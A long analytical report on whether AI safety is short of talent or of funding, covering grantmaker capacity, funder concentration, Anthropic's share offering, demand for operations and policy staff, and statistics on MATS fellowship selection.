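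Another commenter argued that an employer who leaves a post empty despite having even one qualified candidate isn't short of talent. The commenter was sure that each post drew at least ten qualified candidates, but had no figures. Even if that is true, filling the posts would directly employ few people. 80,000 Hours thinks the field needs dozens more grantmakers, while fellowships train thousands of people a year.

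### Objections to the shortage of grantmakers

Alexander also doubted that money had to sit unused for lack of staff. He named five organizations, including Apollo, METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. Funding them would take little investigation, since grantmakers already know them. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars. If this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same.

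Without discussing particular organizations, Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good grantee might still need money. It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving. It may have room to grow but still be waiting for someone to assess its new plans. Or its extra work may do some good, but less per dollar than the foundation requires.

Only the wait for an assessment comes from a shortage of grantmakers. When extra work falls below the foundation's standard, hiring more grantmakers wouldn't help the organization unless the new staff disagreed with that standard. A funding bar works much like a hiring bar. A foundation can have unspent money and plausible applicants and still say that good opportunities are scarce. Muehlhauser didn't say how often each reason applied.

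A different objection compares the number of grantmakers with the number of people they fund. One commenter divided an estimated 1,400 workers in the field by 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers each. If organizations average about ten staff, each grantmaker has roughly three organizations to look after, which doesn't sound like much. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the more relevant number was how many people could work in the field if someone funded them. The reply explains why grantmakers want to do more, but without an estimate of that number, it doesn't show how many more grantmakers the field needs.

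Foundations could also delegate more decisions. FTX's charitable fund let outsiders choose grants, and one commenter had heard a rumor that it had 100 to 200 of these outside grantmakers. Bergal thought they found the work easier to fit around other commitments because they could pick projects that excited them, whereas her fund managers had to get through whatever applications arrived. She considered a similar system for the Long-Term Future Fund but expected it to miss some good applications. Delegating would probably get money to more people sooner but lead to more mistakes, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how harmful a bad grant can be.

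### Dependence on one funder

Żurek guesses in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. She adds that it avoids whole groups of projects, which she doesn't list, because of constraints on its public position. Most of its money comes from another foundation, Good Ventures, which has stopped funding some areas in the past. Hazell sometimes couldn't fund things he thought were good. This was rarely a serious problem for him, but he knew others for whom it was much worse.

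Other funders haven't always been fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which provided 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. The fund appealed to the public for donations in 2023, partly to become more independent. It hoped that small projects could then disagree with Open Philanthropy without worrying so much about their funding.

It's hard for outsiders to tell whether work goes unfunded because a donor refuses to support it or because grantmakers lack the expertise to assess it. Hiring more specialists could solve only the second problem. A critic commenting on Mendel's post argued that Coefficient Giving was able to support more work on the hardest theoretical problems in alignment but mostly didn't, because few of its grantmakers understood them. One of Mendel's colleagues said that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and less useful grants for theory and interpretability.

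Nobody seems to have counted how many people lack jobs because of these restrictions, but the restrictions can't explain the whole oversupply. Applicant pools are also crowded in empirical technical research, which Coefficient Giving funds heavily. If its restrictions were a major cause, qualified applicants should be much more common in the areas it avoids than in the ones it funds.

### Whether new money becomes jobs

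Grants from Coefficient Giving's technical team more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. On the 80,000 Hours job board, average monthly AI openings were only about 20% higher in the 14 months after 2024 than in 2024. This is a rough test, but if money had been the only limit, openings should have grown much faster.

This isn't strong evidence, because the board also includes companies and governments, and a grant made in late 2025 might not lead to a hire until well into 2026. Some grants pay for several years of work, and others pay academics or buy computing power. New money can also fund training places instead of jobs, as with the $50 million Kairos raised for its training programs, including SPAR.

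Some funders also report that money is going unspent. Muehlhauser writes that if Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have directed usually sits in an account for another year. Other major funders have told 80,000 Hours that they give less because they have limited staff. These people know the situation first-hand, but they were recruiting grantmakers or encouraging others to become grantmakers, and they haven't said how much money is unspent. Coefficient Giving also plans to more than double its AI safety spending in 2026, so it is still giving out a large part of its money.

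Foundations could have a large unspent balance for reasons other than a lack of staff. In 2023, Hobbhahn sometimes heard people argue for saving most of the money until AI was much more advanced. He also suspected that funders were waiting for good proposals while potential founders were waiting for signs of available funding. A foundation could end that wait by promising starter grants in advance, without hiring many people.

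Governments can also pay for jobs directly. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post says the field's funders include the UK's AI Security Institute and ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The commenter doesn't say how much either gives.

### Money from Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's public listing may provide a much larger test of whether money is the limit. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That money went to the company, so donations would have to come from shareholders, including the co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

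Large gifts may take a while. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing shareholders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days, or until about mid-May 2027, and that the co-founders can't for up to 365 days. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, so some donations could come sooner. The offering is too recent to have had much effect on hiring.

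In a forecast cited by 80,000 Hours, Nan Ransohoff estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could eventually give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes. If 5% of the lower figure went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.85 billion more each year. If each grantmaker distributed $22 million a year, the field would need more than 80 additional grantmakers, which is at least as many as Hazell counts today.

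The new donors could also make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, unless they mostly follow its advice. Coefficient Giving already advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. Donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic might hesitate to support organizations that criticize the company or want to slow it down. Jobs at such organizations could remain scarce even if total funding tripled.

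## The case that the field attracts the wrong mix of skills

More funding would let employers advertise more posts, but they would still need suitable people to fill them. Many people in AI safety think the field has too many junior researchers and too few of almost everyone else. If so, hundreds of researchers can be looking for work while organizations spend months searching for a head of operations or someone who knows how Congress works. The shortage of other staff may even cause the surplus of researchers. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek points out that a good head of operations can enable an organization to hire several more researchers.

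### What the training programs produce

In mid-April 2026 alone, Żurek found at least three forum posts about the difficulty of hiring operations staff and field-builders, who recruit, train and connect other people in the field. One post came from organizers of training programs who were about to open a new program for generalists. They expected about 20 research fellowships, including part-time ones such as SPAR, to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven programs for other kinds of work to train around 300. The programs in the second group were for journalists, startup founders, political staff, communicators and university organizers, and none was specifically for operations staff.

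That makes seven or eight research fellows for every fellow doing other work. But the organizers also thought that a few thousand people in the field did research and a few hundred did other work, so the training roughly matches the current workforce. Job postings are better evidence of a mismatch, since only 43% of the 3,654 roles that 80,000 Hours listed over three years called for research skills. Even the postings overstate the problem, because employers can hire accountants and many engineers from other industries without any AI safety training.

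In 2025, a student who had been rejected from one fellowship after another suggested that the focus on research might skew the whole field's mix of skills. Fellowships choose people for their research ability, and the few they admit are the most likely to stay in the field. When these people later move into policy or management, they are often working in their second-best skill. Someone at the 99th percentile for advocacy but the 94th for research may miss out on a fellowship and never enter the field. The student also thought that employers treat a research fellowship as proof of commitment, so an outside manager with an MBA and years in industry would look less committed than a researcher who became a manager, even if the outsider had started a local AI safety group.

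Someone who had done a lot of hiring replied that, given only those two candidates, they would choose the researcher. They had taught researchers to manage people adequately, but they couldn't give a career manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. This reply changed the student's mind. A former civil servant agreed with it. They had once taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruist organization, and everyone in the class dropped out.

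This is a good argument for promoting researchers to manage research, but many leadership jobs involve other work. Of 349 leadership roles in the 80,000 Hours data, 52% called for management skills, 36% for operations and fewer than 9% for research. These labels cover only the main skills for each job, so some roles not labelled as research may still require technical knowledge.

### Why hundreds apply and almost none suit

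According to the organizers, a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist post may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five are qualified. "Qualified" here means competent, committed to the mission and already knowledgeable about AI safety. The organizers, who had a new program to promote, based these numbers on their own hiring and on anecdotes from unnamed employers.

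Numbers this low are plausible when an employer requires several uncommon qualifications. Suppose 400 people apply to run an organization's operations. If 10% have enough experience, 5% know the field well, and the two are unrelated, only two people have both (400 × 0.10 × 0.05). In practice there may be none, because people who have spent 15 years running a company's operations have rarely spent much time around AI safety. If the employer stopped requiring knowledge of the field, 40 people would qualify. Żurek heard that employers mostly have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who don't share the mission.

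Employers also compete for the same few people. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, candidates who have what employers want tend to receive several offers, and the next-best candidate is often much weaker. If ten employers with one post each would hire only the same four people, six posts stay empty however many others apply.

The field may lack people who can work independently more than it lacks people in particular occupations. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications all had trouble finding people who cared deeply about AI risk and could lead work on their own. Candidates could show this through years of experience or a few impressive projects. If the main shortage is of independent workers, moving junior researchers into junior operations jobs won't help much.

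Calls for more "generalists" can therefore mislead people. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of trying to enter the field as a freelance web designer. Career advisers had told Marais that the field needed her skills, but she rarely saw that need on job boards. By June she had some promising leads but no paid contract. A commenter suggested that people should at least specify that the field needs highly skilled generalists.

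Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, replied that this was hard to put in an advertisement. Calling the job "senior" would put off talented young people. Asking for specific experience would exclude people who could do the job without it. Asking for a "highly skilled generalist" would mostly test applicants' confidence. West could ask trusted contacts to recommend people who met his standard, but then he wouldn't hire anyone from outside his circle.

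### Heads of operations and chiefs of staff

The evidence of a shortage of senior operations staff is fairly consistent. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organizations described the people they found hardest to hire, who included great chiefs of staff. Żurek reached a similar conclusion from unpublished data and interviews, including five of her own with senior operations professionals.

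She distinguishes between two kinds of operations work. "Hard" operations include finance and law, where professional expertise matters most and employers can usually hire from outside the field. "Soft" operations include running programs and managing talent. Employers usually want people in these jobs to know AI safety well, so they have far fewer candidates to choose from.

Not every employer has trouble hiring for operations. In April 2026 interviews with people from a handful of AI safety organizations, someone who matches candidates with jobs said about half of the roles they filled in a year were related to operations. But the leader of a small research organization said operations hiring wasn't one of its main challenges, because it had recently filled its operations post through a referral. An organization may need only one head of operations, so one hire can end its shortage.

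These reports seem to contradict Hobbhahn, who wrote in 2023 that operations staff were plentiful. A sudden rise in demand probably doesn't explain the difference, since *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?* found that operations roles already made up more than a third of those it counted on the 80,000 Hours job board in May 2023.

A difference in seniority explains more. In the April interviews, several people said there were plenty of motivated juniors but too few people with years of experience. Organizations have also grown since 2023. A group of five needs someone who can arrange travel and pay invoices, while a group of 30 may need someone who has already built a finance or recruitment team. Hobbhahn could easily have had many good candidates for the junior job when few people could do the senior one.

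Seniority can't fully explain the hiring difficulty, because the training organizers also had trouble filling posts they thought capable juniors could learn. They believe fewer people now aim for such jobs. Research programs have multiplied, some of the old routes into these jobs have disappeared, and people who expect powerful AI soon may not want to spend years learning a new role. Employers may also have raised their standards, but there don't seem to be comparable assessments of operations applicants from 2023 and 2026 that would show whether they have.

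Pay gives some reason to doubt how severe the shortage of operations staff is. Żurek notes that technical jobs typically pay better, which is one reason most organizers of university AI safety groups still want to become researchers. If good operations staff were much harder to find than researchers, employers should be offering them more. But nonprofits compete with AI companies for researchers, so research salaries could stay higher even when operations staff are scarcer.

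### Information security specialists

AI companies need security specialists to stop outsiders from stealing their models, and regulators need people who understand how that could happen, but few programs train people for this work. In a 2023 survey that Żurek cites, respondents often said the field needed information security experts. Security skills appeared in 19% of the 3,654 postings on the 80,000 Hours board, and in 49% of the 645 at six leading AI companies.

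Job postings show that employers want security specialists, but not whether they struggle to find them. 80,000 Hours also leaves out most jobs at AI companies, so security makes up a larger share of its listings than of those companies' hiring.

About 46% of the security postings were at those six companies, which can afford to recruit experienced people from other industries. Nonprofits and regulators may find this harder because they usually pay less. It is also hard to predict how many specialists the field will need, since AI models such as Claude Mythos can now do some security work.

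### Policy staff with government experience

Governance organizations seem to want people who know how government works from the inside. MATS's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or what powers regulators have. Candidates can learn some of this by reading, but they usually need to work in government to learn when a proposal has a chance, how to get it through a bureaucracy and how to build relationships across party lines.

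Much of policy work is explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos and reports. Successful candidates could also work with people who disagreed with them, accept partial wins and keep going when the process was frustrating. Interviewees thought these abilities separated them from candidates who were good at analysis but struggled in policy work. A research fellowship that ends with a paper gives people little practice at any of this, so interviewees preferred placements in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks.

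Policy experience may not take long to get. Respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey listed it among the hardest things to find, but considered one to three years plenty. Junior applicants could therefore become much more useful within a few years if they can get a first job in government.

Many aspiring AI safety workers can't take policy jobs. Work on US policy usually requires living in Washington or spending a lot of time there, and work on EU policy usually requires living in Brussels. Some public institutions hire only citizens or require a security clearance. An EU office that can hire only EU citizens gains nothing from a surplus of American applicants. The survey's respondents also had trouble finding both European citizens who know about AI and Mandarin speakers.

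The public evidence on governance hiring is thin. The most detailed account Żurek found dates from 2023, when think tanks, nonprofits and AI companies wanted researchers who could develop their own research agendas. Newer, unpublished information suggests a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. MATS did few governance interviews, and 80,000 Hours didn't report how many of its 38 respondents mentioned policy experience.

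In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked a smaller share of policy applicants than of empirical applicants. This is only weak evidence of a shortage of suitable policy candidates, because policy mentors may also have had fewer places to offer.

### Whether employers demand too much prior knowledge

Employers often reject experienced outsiders for lacking "context", which usually means knowledge of AI safety's ideas, organizations and priorities. Some also use it to mean commitment to the mission. A commenter on Marais's post distinguished the two, arguing that someone can understand a product and its customers very well and still leave as soon as a better job comes along. Employers who confuse the two may reject a committed person who hasn't yet learned the field's vocabulary.

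One of the training organizers defended the requirement for small organizations, where a program manager makes important strategic decisions almost every week, such as whom to admit or which projects to support. Newcomers tend to make these decisions badly because their first ideas about the field's priorities are often wrong. In this organizer's experience, they can take months to learn enough, and many never do. Larger organizations can more easily hire for narrow jobs that require less judgment about AI safety.

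An operations manager at a think tank that works on dozens of subjects thought a good program manager could learn a new field in two or three weeks. Managing people and projects takes much longer to learn, so the manager suspected that employers were screening for knowledge of the field, which is easier to pick up. Several people in the April interviews also thought that senior professionals could learn enough within weeks. One organization had hired someone with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, who soon made a large difference. Someone who had run a small AI safety group doubted that most people could learn so fast without a lot of individual mentoring.

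How long an outsider needs to learn the field depends partly on the job. An outsider can run payroll or negotiate a lease almost immediately, but choosing fellows or advising donors requires an opinion about which research is useful. People who say outsiders need only a few weeks and people who say they need months may disagree because they are thinking of different jobs.

Even so, some employers probably ask for too much. Several respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship can teach people enough about AI for jobs outside technical research, if they are talented or have one to three years of relevant experience. The training organizers' count of zero to five qualified applicants mostly covers posts that required more knowledge than a course provides, so it doesn't show that good candidates are scarce for jobs where a course would be enough, or that the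 posts it covers needed the extra knowledge.

The 2026 interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field give a better idea of how employers screen outsiders. The professionals averaged about 15 years of experience in areas such as government, law, consulting and technology. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, more than they would expect for a higher-level job in another industry. Others met interviewers who didn't seem to know how to assess their profession.

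Five people on the hiring side similarly described questions about values that mostly tested whether a candidate had attended the right events, joined the right programs and learned the right terms. Three organizations said they had difficulty judging credentials from outside the field, which may lead them to reject able people.

The interviews are biased, because most of the professionals came forward after reading an article about how hard it was to enter the field, and both interviewers were trying to move into AI safety. The accounts show that such screening happens, but not how often it excludes someone who would have done the job well.

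One reader of the interviews had spent more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government. Several people in AI safety had told this reader, though not about a particular vacancy, that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound to be a good fit. If hiring managers share this view, they may be turning away people with the kind of experience that governance organizations say they can't find.

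Field-building raises the same question about where employers look. Żurek wrote that effective altruist organizers were almost the only group of experienced field-builders outside AI safety. A commenter called this astounding. The Sierra Club, a US environmental group, has organized people for about 130 years and has chapters in every state, and labor, religious and voter registration movements also have long experience. The commenter thought that tens of thousands of people did such work and that AI safety employers weren't looking in the right places.

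Żurek replied that these people exist but are hard to find, because they have no shared professional community and their job titles rarely include "field-building". This explains why an employer might miss them, but in saying it Żurek also conceded much of the commenter's point. Someone who has run volunteer chapters for a labor union might be well suited to supporting university groups or organizing events, even if they would need much longer to learn how to select researchers or advise donors.

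Employers could test more outsiders by first giving them short contracts for tasks such as writing a communications plan or improving a recruitment process, as a commenter on Marais's post suggested. The employer would get some useful work and see how quickly the person learned about AI safety, without committing to a permanent hire.

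## Whether rejected applicants could do the work

Hobbhahn's estimate of 2 to 20 suitable people per place assumes that many of the applicants he saw rejected would have done useful work. Others in the field think the rejections are mostly sound. They argue that a few researchers produce most of the value, that fast growth weakens a field's shared understanding, and that popular programs attract people who are mainly good at getting admitted.

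### A few exceptional researchers

Hobbhahn had heard people argue that talent in AI safety follows a power law, meaning a few people produce most of the useful work. If those people already get jobs, the field loses little by turning the rest away.

*There should be more AI safety orgs* argues that even if few people could contribute meaningfully, the 100 to 500 then working in the field were probably too few for such a large problem. It also argues that the best researchers get more done with a team around them, so other people are still useful if they meet a certain standard. But a team helps only if it saves the researcher more time than it takes up.

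Hobbhahn also pointed out that a power law doesn't justify any particular cutoff, since someone could use it to defend a field of 500, 10,000 or a million people. In a Pareto distribution, the standard power law, people above any cutoff produce on average α/(α − 1) times as much as a person exactly at the cutoff. A lower α means more unequal output. If α is 1.25, the top 10% of people produce about 63% of the total, and the average person above a cutoff produces five times as much as the person at it, whether that cutoff admits 100 people or 10,000. So an employer can't tell from the inequality alone when to stop hiring. It has to compare what the next person would produce with the salary and supervision they would need.

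His other reply was that nobody can easily predict who will be exceptional. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places. Ten would each produce 99 units of useful research and the other 990 would produce one unit each, so the ten account for half the total. If a program admits five of the ten, its 100 fellows would produce 590 units, while the 900 people it rejects could have produced 1,390. Yet the average rejected applicant would have produced about 1.5 units, compared with 5.9 for the average fellow. An employer who picked a rejected applicant at random would have a 1 in 180 chance of getting one of the top ten.

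The program in this example selects far better than chance, but the applicants it rejects still account for most of the potential research. Unequal talent is a good reason to select carefully, but it also means that more research is lost with each mistake.

Some jobs also require rarer abilities than others. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that people who can lead research are scarce, while engineers and other contributors are relatively easy to train or hire. He noted that when one researcher joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it immediately hired five people despite a long hiring freeze. Presumably those five were already good enough to hire but had nobody to lead them.

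### Dilution

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd summarizes the influential 2022 memo on dilution in one sentence, without naming its author, as an argument against "mass movement building" in AI safety. Kidd had already answered similar criticism in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). Critics at the time thought recruitment programs were growing the field too fast. They expected the programs to produce more aspiring researchers than there were jobs, to send some people into work that makes AI more capable, and to bring in too many people with naive views or a habit of deferring to others.

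University clubs, retreats and workshops on AI risk multiplied in 2022 and 2023. According to *ideas for improving epistemics in ai safety outreach*, many of the organizers weren't experts in AI safety or machine learning, and they had less reason to check their arguments because they were focused on getting people to contribute.

A commenter on Kidd's 2025 post compared dilution to "Eternal September", a term from early internet forums. New students used to arrive each September and learn the local customs, until newcomers began arriving all year and overwhelmed the people who could teach them. The commenter argued that a field can pass on its culture and knowledge only if it grows slowly enough.

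The faster a field grows, the fewer experienced people it has to teach each newcomer. If nobody leaves, a field that grows 25% a year, the rate Kidd reports for researchers, always has about 20% of its people in their first year. At 78% a year, the top of the range Kidd wants, the share is 44%. At Hobbhahn's tenfold growth every two years, it is 68%, so each person with at least a year's experience would have about two newcomers to teach.

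Kidd said he didn't really understand the worry about dilution. Most smart people don't work on AI safety, so he thought newcomers wouldn't necessarily lower the average, and that even if they did, the field would achieve more in total. He suggested raising standards for grants and selective programs, moderating online forums more strictly and, as a last resort, cutting grants to slow the field's growth. The commenter replied that filtering takes money and skilled people's time, and that programs overlook more good candidates when they have to filter harder. Weaker local groups could also leave promising newcomers without the peers they need to develop before they apply to a program like MATS.

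Oliver Habryka was almost certainly the critic who warned Kidd that weak applicants learn to imitate strong ones. Another commenter attributes the argument to him, and the critic mentions hiring for Lightcone, the nonprofit Habryka runs. The critic added that people who feel unfairly excluded have a reason to make selection less accurate. He compared the result to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and stop trusting any seller.

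Suppose a test passes 90% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones. With 100 of each, 90 strong and 10 weak applicants pass. If 900 more weak people apply, 100 weak applicants pass in total, and 47% of those who pass are strong. If weak applicants then learn to pass 30% of the time, that share falls to 23%. If the program switches to a harder test that passes 60% of strong applicants and 2% of weak ones, the share rises to 75%, but the program rejects 40 strong applicants instead of 10.

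If Habryka is right about imitation, programs may have good reason to be strict and still reject more capable people as the programs become more popular. Another commenter, who works in field-building, doubted that the problem was so severe. Investment banks, consulting firms and trading firms also attract people who tailor themselves to the hiring criteria, and these firms seem to do fine. But the commenter admitted that AI safety organizations often get poor feedback on whether someone's work is useful.

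### The dispute over MATS fellows

In the same November 2025 discussion, Kidd wrote that MATS's standard had risen with every program for four years. Habryka was astonished, because he thought the median fellow had obviously become worse over the last few cohorts. He claimed that by the end of the program, half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. He wrote that recent fellows might be better at machine learning but would contribute less to the field than the early fellows.

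Kidd cited the falling acceptance rate and rising mentor ratings, coding scores and job placements. Habryka replied that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people tried to game the process. He suspected that ratings had risen because more of the mentors now wanted little besides machine learning skill. Kidd thought this was basically right and saw it as an improvement. He bet that the average fellow spent much more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier. He added that most of the technical mentors Habryka admired seemed to think people could learn strategic judgment on the job.

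Kidd and Habryka were mostly measuring different things. Kidd meant technical skill, and Habryka meant concern about AI risk and understanding of it, so one could have risen while the other fell. But they disagreed directly about whether half of the fellows were unable to explain the risk. Kidd said that, in his experience, this was wrong.

Someone who had been a fellow in both the fourth and eighth cohorts (summer 2023 and summer 2025) guessed that quality had gone down slightly. This fellow found more people impressive in the earlier cohort, but also more people very incompetent. Most of the 2025 fellows were very concerned about existential risk, though some seemed never to have thought about it. Another commenter suggested that any decline could be because the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, most of whom had since taken part or applied.

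MATS does select for some understanding of AI risk. In summer 2026, it asked applicants to rank a list of AI risks and scored how closely their order matched a reference answer. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the top-scoring fifth of applicants and 3.8% of the bottom fifth, according to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, a page on the unsigned website that analyzed the selection. However, most of this difference arose because low scorers rarely reached the mentors, and matching a reference list is a crude sign of understanding. The page also cites a memo in which Chris Ackerman, like Habryka, favors filtering more aggressively on whether people work on AI safety for the right reasons.

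Concern about risk matters more for some jobs than for others. Habryka said he had been thinking of people he would hire at Lightcone, and felt much less strongly about what the field as a whole needed. A MATS mentor cared less about whether people were concerned about risk than about whether they wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works, and found most projects at a recent MATS poster session shallow. The mentor partly blamed incentives, because fellows' careers benefit most from results that other people can easily recognize. One applicant without a PhD or coding skills had struggled to find any mentor who wanted a fellow to spend the time just thinking about intelligence. Habryka or this mentor might therefore choose someone whom MATS rejects for weak coding.

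A capable recruit who doesn't care about the risks could also do harm. Someone who helped MIRI recruit between 2018 and 2020 said their most obvious success was a person who decided to work on AI safety, then took a job a few months later making OpenAI's models more capable. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at leading AI companies, and had guessed in 2023 that one more median fellow working on safety was worth five to ten median capabilities researchers. On those figures, the harm is small compared with the benefit. The harm would be larger if safety work at AI companies also sped up AI development, since another 22% of alumni do safety work at for-profit companies.

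### What MATS's selection predicts

The website's main analysis of MATS compares applications with the ratings that mentors later gave fellows. In three cohorts, applicants' scores on a CodeSignal coding test predicted admission with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78. This means a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But among the people MATS admitted, coding scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings.

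A high AUC for admission doesn't show that the test measured anything useful. If a program admitted everyone above a certain score and nobody below it, the test would have an AUC of 1 even if the scores were random.

Applications as a whole predicted ratings better than the coding test did. Their features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts, from winter 2024–25 to winter 2026 (correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51). The website's summary gives a maximum of about 25%, which is close to the three-cohort average of 23% but lower than the second cohort's 34%. An applicant's publication record was the most consistent predictor.

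Part of the unexplained variation comes from how mentors rate fellows. Mentors rated four qualities, but a single factor accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in their scores, probably because a mentor's overall impression of a fellow influenced every score. Some mentors may also score more generously than others. If these differences between mentors caused half of the variation in ratings, even a perfect application form could explain only the other half.

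MATS also has reviewers assess fellows' research plans. In 2023, these plans had to name a threat from AI and explain how the project would help. The reviewers' assessments were only weakly related to mentors' ratings, and the relationship weakened from one cohort to the next. Reviewers and mentors may have valued different qualities, much as Habryka and Kidd did.

The average ratings barely moved over the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026, so they don't support either man's claim of a trend. In each cohort, about 25% to 35% of fellows counted as high quality. Kidd had said that ratings were consistently rising, which they weren't over this period. But the figures don't include the early cohorts that Habryka preferred, and mentors who mainly want technical skill could give steady ratings while fellows' understanding of AI risk declined.

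The website has little evidence that people get in by collecting AI safety credentials. The number of kinds of AI safety activity applicants listed was barely better than chance at predicting whether a mentor ranked them (AUC 0.525). Applications with more AI-written text, as judged by detection software, also tended to do worse. Neither measure would detect more skillful imitation.

### Why a useful test can look useless

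Mentors can rate only the people MATS admits, who tend to have similarly high test scores. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it can make a good test look less predictive than it is. Suppose ten people take a test and a program admits the four with the highest scores. The second row shows how well each person would perform in the program, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
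|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

Across all ten people, the correlation between score and performance is 0.92, but among the four with scores of 7 to 10, it is zero. The program would see no sign that the test worked, even though it had picked the best four people, whose average performance is 8.5 compared with 3.5 for the others. A worthless test could produce the same result, and the program couldn't tell the difference because it never learns how the other six would have performed.

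Range restriction usually shrinks a correlation without removing it. If the test alone decides who gets in and performance rises steadily with the score, a correlation of *r* among all applicants becomes *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²) among those admitted, where *u* is the spread of scores among admitted people divided by the spread among all applicants. If admission halves the spread, a correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.28. So range restriction of this kind probably can't fully explain why MATS's coding scores had almost no correlation with ratings.

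The test may be a poor guide to research ability, but MATS also considered other qualities. An applicant with a low coding score needed other unusual strengths, such as excellent publications, while a brilliant programmer could get in without them. Among fellows, the weaker programmers would therefore tend to be better at other parts of research, which could offset the advantage of coding skill.

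The website recommends that MATS drop the coding test or give it less weight. That may be sensible, but the lack of correlation among fellows is weak support for it. Without the test, MATS might admit people it used to screen out, and they could perform much worse.

MATS's scores illustrate how prediction gets harder in a narrower group. Its overall score predicted which applicants mentors would rank, with an AUC of 0.82 in the whole applicant pool but only 0.68 in the final stage. Even in that stage, mentors ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring tenths. The score seems to be good at identifying clear mismatches but much worse at ordering plausible candidates. The AUCs measure how well it predicts mentors' choices, not research quality.

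The evidence therefore suggests that MATS makes noisy choices near its cutoff, but not that most of the people it rejects are as good as its fellows.

### People on either side of the cutoff

Kidd wrote in 2023 that two months of working with fellows was sometimes too short to identify the truly promising researchers, which was one reason MATS offered a four-month extension. Mentors learn much less from an application, so they probably can't rank similar candidates reliably.

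Returning applicants offer a little evidence about people MATS has rejected. They do better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them get through the early stages. Some may have been good enough the first time, others may have improved, and the weakest may not have reapplied. The website recommends recording how each returning applicant did before, which would help distinguish these explanations.

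A program could also spend several years following the applicants it narrowly admitted and those it narrowly rejected. But because the two groups would be almost equally strong at the start, any difference between their later careers would mostly reflect how much the fellowship helped.

A program has to let some lower-ranked applicants do the work to test their ability directly. This already happens when someone withdraws and a person on the waiting list takes the place. Reviewers who don't know how each fellow got in could compare the research of fellows from the waiting list with that of the first choices. To learn about applicants further down the ranking, the program would have to admit a few of them at random.

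One cohort is too small for a precise answer. MATS's summer 2026 waiting list had 63 people. With that many on each side of the cutoff, the margin of error for the difference in employment rates would be about 17 percentage points if roughly half of each group found jobs. Combining four cohorts of that size would reduce it to about 9 points.

Kidd proposed a different study that would compare the results of several training programs over time. He was willing to bet that SPAR participants have much less research impact on average than MATS fellows, though he acknowledged that the programs differ in many ways. Habryka agreed that MATS would do worse if it accepted everyone. But if Kidd's study followed only the people each program admitted, it couldn't separate the effects of better selection and full-time training, and it would provide no evidence about the people MATS rejected.

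If waiting-list fellows did as well as the first choices, and randomly admitted people from the middle of the pool did nearly as well, Hobbhahn's higher estimates would become plausible. If performance dropped sharply just below the waiting list, the number of capable applicants MATS turns down would be closer to the few dozen on that list than to its total of 2,000 or so rejections.

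## What candidates did about the competition

Nobody has followed up with the roughly 2,000 people MATS turned down in summer 2026, so there is little information about what rejected applicants do next. The table lists the few available figures. All but the first cover only people who got into at least one fellowship, and these people probably had better options than most applicants.

| Response | Share | Group |
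|---|---|---|
| Applying again | 26% | MATS applicants in summer 2026 who had applied before |
| Doing more than one fellowship | 21.5% | 647 current and former fellows from nine programs |
| Independent research | 29% | 72 MATS alumni who answered a 2024 survey |
| Graduate study | 22% | MATS fellows within five months of a 2024 extension |
| Working at a leading AI company outside its safety teams | 4.5% | The same 647 fellows |

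Nobody seems to have counted the candidates who applied to many programs at once, took an ordinary software or policy job, or gave up. The evidence is anecdotal and comes mostly from online forums for people interested in the field, where those who lose interest rarely post.

### Applying to many programs

One applicant logged the time spent on seven programs, mostly for winter 2026. The MATS application took 22 hours and didn't lead to an offer: four hours went to the general application, 13 to applications for particular streams, two to a coding test and three to a work test. Astra, a full-time fellowship in Berkeley, accepted the same coding score and references. Its application took another 15.5 hours and led to an offer. ERA took 3.5 hours and also made an offer. SPAR made a third, so the applicant had three offers for about 60 hours of work.

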